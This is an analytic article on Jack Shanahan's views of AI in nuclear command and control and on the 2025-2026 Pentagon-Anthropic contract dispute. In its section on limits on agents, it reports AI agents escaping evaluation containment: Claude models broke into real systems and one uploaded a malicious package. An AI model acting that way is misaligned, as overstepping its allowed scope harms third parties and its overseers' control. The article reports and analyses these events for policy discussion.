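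In another endnote, Shanahan wrote that he was "equally wary" of people who dismiss a machine's contribution in favour of gut instinct, an error that can be "equally calamitous" in nuclear matters. An officer who believes a false warning may help to start a war, but ignoring a correct one may deprive a country of its chance to protect its leaders and forces.

### The case for AI in nuclear warning

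Other analysts put more weight on the benefits. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Scharre argued that well-designed AI could improve early warning and make a country's ability to retaliate more resilient, and that both would strengthen deterrence. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), Agahi thought AI could improve how warning information is processed, verified and presented. Lin thought AI could resolve conflicting signals sooner but might also produce more false signals.

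Shanahan accepts much of this. He listed better early warning, verification of arms control agreements and safer warheads among the possible stabilising effects. When he judged that the risks are likely to outweigh the benefits "on balance", he was referring in particular to greatly speeding up nuclear decisions and reducing human involvement in launches. Readers have sometimes attributed a broader view to him. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quoted a sentence about "destabilizing dynamics" as his own, although he had attributed it to other scholars.

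Much of the remaining disagreement is about what governments would do with the time saved. If AI cuts the processing of a warning from five minutes to one and the deadline for a decision stays the same, the president gains four minutes to think. That gain disappears if planners or an adversary's faster forces shorten the deadline to match. More information could also use up the time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warned that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

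Software that reliably finds submerged submarines gives its owner better intelligence, but it also threatens the weapons that the other side counts on to survive a first strike. Shanahan feared that the threatened country would then have more reason to strike early. Better warning does not remove this danger, because it comes from AI working as intended.

### The speech and article of 2026

Shanahan spoke at the National Press Club in Washington on 11 September 2026. In the text of the speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the "most consequential" AI risks to nuclear operations may come from AI that changes the information environment, speeds up decisions, shapes what commanders believe and increasingly acts "in the world on our behalf". The 2025 article had treated agents as a technology that the military would eventually adopt,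 but in 2026 his main message included the actions of agents as well as false information.

He also defended the distinction between NC2 and NC3, which critics had found pedantic. He called the criticism fair at the time but "much less so today", because frontier models can affect the two in very different ways. Besides automation bias, he warned of "epistemic capture", which he thought more insidious and potentially more dangerous. The phrase seems to mean losing any independent basis for judging the machine. An officer with automation bias fails to check the radar, but officials whose reports, summaries and forecasts all come from related models, like the leader in Lin's automated chain, would have nothing separate to check against.

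CNAS lists a piece by Shanahan called *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, and Arms Control Today carried an article with that title on 1 November. In the passage that CNAS quotes, he warned of "learning the hard way" that giving an agentic system a goal is much easier than trying "to specify everything". This refines his 2025 claim that enforcing what agents must not do would be "far more difficult" than directing them towards specific tasks. It adds an earlier step, since people must think of a rule before they can make an agent obey it.

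### Limits on agents and the escapes of 2026

There is reason to expect Shanahan to be right about both. Somebody can usually check whether an agent has completed a task, for example by running the program it repaired, but a prohibition has to hold on every path the agent might take, including paths its designers never imagined.

Engineers can, however, enforce some prohibitions without relying on the agent to obey. An agent on a computer with no outside connection cannot attack a distant network, whatever its instructions or reasoning. This kind of barrier is the obvious defence for nuclear systems.

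Events in 2026 showed how such a barrier can fail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to CNAS's summary of *Sovereign Agents*, a paper by Ben Hayum. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to others. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and played down signs that the targets were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

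These cases support Shanahan's worry about specification more clearly than his claim about enforcement. The testers gave the models a hacking task and a false account of where they were. The most important limit, to attack only simulated targets, depended on that account. When the outer barrier failed, the models' own judgement did not make up for it. Because the models were assigned to break into systems, the incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent scheduling missile maintenance would break its limits. But they suggest that an agent near NC3 needs tested physical or technical limits, with written instructions as a supplement.

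### Extinction risk

Despite his concern about agents, Shanahan was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He was commenting on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. His remarks are quoted in what appears to be a reader's comment beneath a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

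He offered no argument against the book's central claim. He did think its proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserved serious consideration, and that the pace of change made this a good time for "prudent steps" against the worst outcomes. He did not say which proposals he meant. The book's main proposal is an international halt to developing more powerful AI, which would be hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement to the Senate that the United States "cannot afford to slow down".

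## The frontier-lab contracts and the Anthropic dispute, July 2025 to December 2026

On 14 July 2025, one week before Shanahan and Frazier's essay on adoption appeared, the Pentagon's CDAO announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had won a contract with the same limit in June. The four companies were to build prototypes, including AI agents, for both combat and administrative work. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start, but the combined limit of $800 million was more than 20 times what the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell had planned seven months earlier to spend on frontier-model pilots.

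In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI lab with a deal to work on classified military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). GZERO Media (2026) reported that Claude had been running on those networks since July 2025 as part of the Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir built that system, which combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture.

### GenAI.mil

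GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial chatbots. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that staff may use the military version of ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

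The portal had 80,000 users at its launch and 1.5 million a day by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). In September a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The June figure is daily and the September one weekly, so they don't show how much use grew over the summer. About half a million people were "power users" by then, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

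This is close to Shanahan's 2023 proposal to give staff the tools at once and learn from their experience. But the number of users does not measure how often the answers are wrong. Pentagon officials have used the portal to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Such reports are office work, which Shanahan thought was a suitable place to start, but a false figure in one could mislead the lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon.

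### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Both limits were in the original contract, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Built In reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift their restrictions for government users in unclassified settings.

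In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question: would Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons lead it to refuse if Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States? The answer outraged Michael, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Anthropic later denied the Pentagon's account of the exchange.

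The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by Semafor. It also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment here means control over how a model behaves). Some people at Anthropic feared that the military would trust the models too much, too early. In January, US forces also used Claude in the operation to seize the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic worsened. By mid-February an administration official was threatening to end the relationship, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

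Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Officials warned that the Pentagon could cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain wider authority over the company's products. Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept use "for all lawful purposes". Amodei refused the day before the deadline, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*. Amodei said the last two threats were contradictory, because one treated his company as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security.

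On Friday President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and minutes after the deadline Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The label bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using a firm's technology in government work and is normally reserved for firms with ties to China, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while finding a replacement, Semafor reported. The talks may have been less hopeless than they looked, since on 4 March Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" to agreed language, according to an email described in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026).

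### Shanahan's post of 26 February

Shanahan published his view on LinkedIn the day before the deadline. He wrote that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side because he had been "square in the middle of Project Maven & Google". Yet he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "more so than I was to Google's in 2018", O'Brien reported. The published extracts do not include his reason for the difference. One likely reason is that Google withdrew from work on software that found objects in video, while Anthropic wanted to continue nearly all its military work. Shanahan described the company as "committed to helping the government".

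A reposted Business Insider article, *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* (2026), quotes Shanahan's post at length. He wrote that no language model "in its current form" should be used in a "fully lethal autonomous weapon system", and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He considered frontier models in general "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and added, "Over-reliance on them at this stage is a recipe for catastrophe." He also found the limit on surveillance reasonable.

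He added that "at least in theory" Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, would not allow such a weapon without enough human oversight. The directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons. He was right to qualify his claim, because the directive doesn't ban these weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

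Shanahan thought the two sides should have settled the matter privately. He had spent three years urging the Pentagon to move faster, but he suspected that something had gone "very wrong during the rush to roll out the models". He wanted government, industry and universities to work out governance for the "secure, reliable, predictable use of all frontier models, from all companies", not a fight with one supplier.

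That last point follows from his technical claim. If no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous weapon, replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok does not solve the problem.

### Unreliability and the right to set limits

Hardly anyone in the dispute contradicted Shanahan about the technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the following week that there were many things the technology "just isn't ready for", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The robotics researcher Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, blamed both the Pentagon and Anthropic's hype, and advised users to "verify, verify, verify". Anthropic, like Shanahan, based its limit on autonomous weapons on what current models can do. It did not oppose such weapons in principle.

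The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". His wording could still allow fully autonomous weapons, because a person who switches on a weapon is involved in its operation even if the weapon then chooses and attacks every target by itself.

Michael was more open about wanting autonomy. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that rival powers and missile defence would require more of it, and that the Pentagon needed a dependable supplier to develop it with. Speed is a good reason to automate missile defence, but that doesn't require a language model. The Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically using radar and much simpler software. Shanahan, who had accepted some autonomous action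 in his 2023 testimony, could agree with Michael about missile defence and still oppose putting language models in weapons.

The harder disagreement was about authority. Altman told his staff that it was really about "control". Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, made a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side, that elected leaders should set military policy rather than company executives. The official who spoke to Axios made a practical one, that the two limits had large grey areas and the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one. If the software refuses a task in the middle of an operation, the commander has a real problem, even if the reason for the refusal is good.

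Anthropic's defenders answered that it was enforcing terms the Pentagon had already signed. A supplier that declines to sell a product for a certain use isn't making military policy, because the buyer can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Anthropic's terms had so much force because Claude was one of very few advanced models available for classified work. The Pentagon could have reduced its dependence on Claude by qualifying more suppliers, without punishing Anthropic.

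Existing law also did not settle the matter as neatly as Parnell suggested. On Semafor, the journalist Reed Albergotti called Anthropic's trouble "a self-inflicted wound", since a contract limited to lawful uses would already exclude illegal surveillance. But *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that, as Hegseth made his announcement, Michael was on the phone asking Anthropic to allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans. If that account is right, the two sides disagreed about a use that the Pentagon considered lawful and Anthropic did not want to support.

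The effect of the limits in OpenAI's agreement depended heavily on who interpreted them. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said it allowed "all lawful use" and was a compromise that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic said the language offered to it would have let the Pentagon set the safeguards aside at will. OpenAI soon amended its terms on surveillance.

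Shanahan endorsed both limits in his post but did not settle whether a company may impose them on an elected government. His technical argument supports the limit on weapons no matter who sets it, so the Pentagon could accept the argument, write the same limit into its own policy and still refuse to let Anthropic enforce it. The argument would also no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. It does not support the limit on surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective. Shanahan gave no argument for that limit, only a moral judgement ("No thanks").

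Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) criticized Anthropic on different grounds. It pointed out that Amodei has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, yet his company sells AI as fast as it can. This is fair criticism of the company's consistency, but it has no bearing on whether a language model can safely choose targets.

### "Not ready" and already in use

In the same post, Shanahan acknowledged that people across the government were using Claude, including for classified work. Two days later, in the second Inquirer article, he called Claude the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military" and said it made no sense to remove it just as service members were becoming skilled with it. Taken literally, "not ready for prime time in national security settings" would be a reason to remove Claude.

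His next sentence, on over-reliance, suggests a way to reconcile the two. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and simulation among Claude's existing uses. A planner could use Claude to compare three supply routes, then check the chosen one before sending the convoy. Skipping that check would be the over-reliance Shanahan feared. On this reading, he objected more to people trusting the software's answers too much than to their using it. This also fits his belief that users learn a tool's limits by working with it.

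But the post doesn't make that distinction, and outsiders would find it hard to apply, because whether a unit relies too much on Claude depends on how its staff behave under pressure, and classification hides most of that. The Iran campaign began two days after the post appeared.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States attacked Iran within 24 hours of declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise targets in the operation, called Epic Fury. Axios reported in late March that the military was still using Claude extensively in the war.

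The US military could process five times as many targets a day with language models in the system, according to GZERO Media's summary of an interview with Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who recorded Shanahan's 2024 forecast. The word "process" is vague, and the figure doesn't show how many people check the results, which affects how long they can spend on each target. In a hypothetical eight-hour day, ten officers reviewing 100 proposed targets would have 48 minutes for each. With 500 targets, they would have less than 10 minutes for each. If 2% of the proposals were wrong, they would also have to find ten errors a day instead of two. Officers could keep the final decision and still end up approving most of what the software proposed.

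That is the overtrust Shanahan warned about, but no public evidence establishes that it happened in Iran or that Claude caused a mistaken strike. Officials partly blamed old intelligence for the school strike, but that does not excuse a targeting system, because software that ranks targets from an outdated database will rank the wrong building with the same confidence as the right one, and faster than people would.

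Shanahan's five-year forecast of February 2024, about AI that recommends weapons or an order of attack, covered only part of this.

| Task | Part of the 2024 forecast? | Reported in the Iran campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating possible targets | No | Yes, with Claude in Maven |
| Ranking targets by priority | Partly | Yes, with Claude in Maven |
| Recommending a weapon | Yes | Yes, by Klare, for Maven as a whole |
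| Selecting and attacking without further human action | No | No |

Generating targets extends what Project Maven's image software did from 2017. Ranking them comes closer to Shanahan's forecast, but an order of attack depends on available aircraft, enemy air defences and timing as well as each target's importance. Only Klare's report of proposed munitions directly concerns the choice of weapons, and it doesn't separate Claude's part from that of Maven's other software. The campaign therefore shows that language models came into use sooner than Shanahan forecast, but it provides much less evidence about which of these tasks they perform well.

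The war also sharpened criticism of the ban. At a CNAS event on 10 March, Paul Scharre asked whether Claude was so valuable that the military needed it or so dangerous that nobody should use it. He called the designation "retribution", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, had resigned on 7 March because she thought surveillance and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they had received.

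### The ban in court

At the same event, Shanahan called the exclusion of "one of the best" American AI companies short-sighted and said, "We're going to regret this decision someday." He hoped the two sides would renegotiate but considered the government's position final.

The courts have since split over Anthropic's two cases. In August District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. In the other, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions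 and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law describes.

The court's majority and Shanahan both worried about unreliability, but the judges meant that Claude might refuse an order, while Shanahan meant that it might get the answer wrong. Removing the restrictions would address only the judges' concern, because a model that accepts every order can still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

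Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a legal victory might not win back the Pentagon's business. Michael said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

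The common governance Shanahan wanted would also need staff. In February 2026, the month of the dispute, the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to congressional auditors cited by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.
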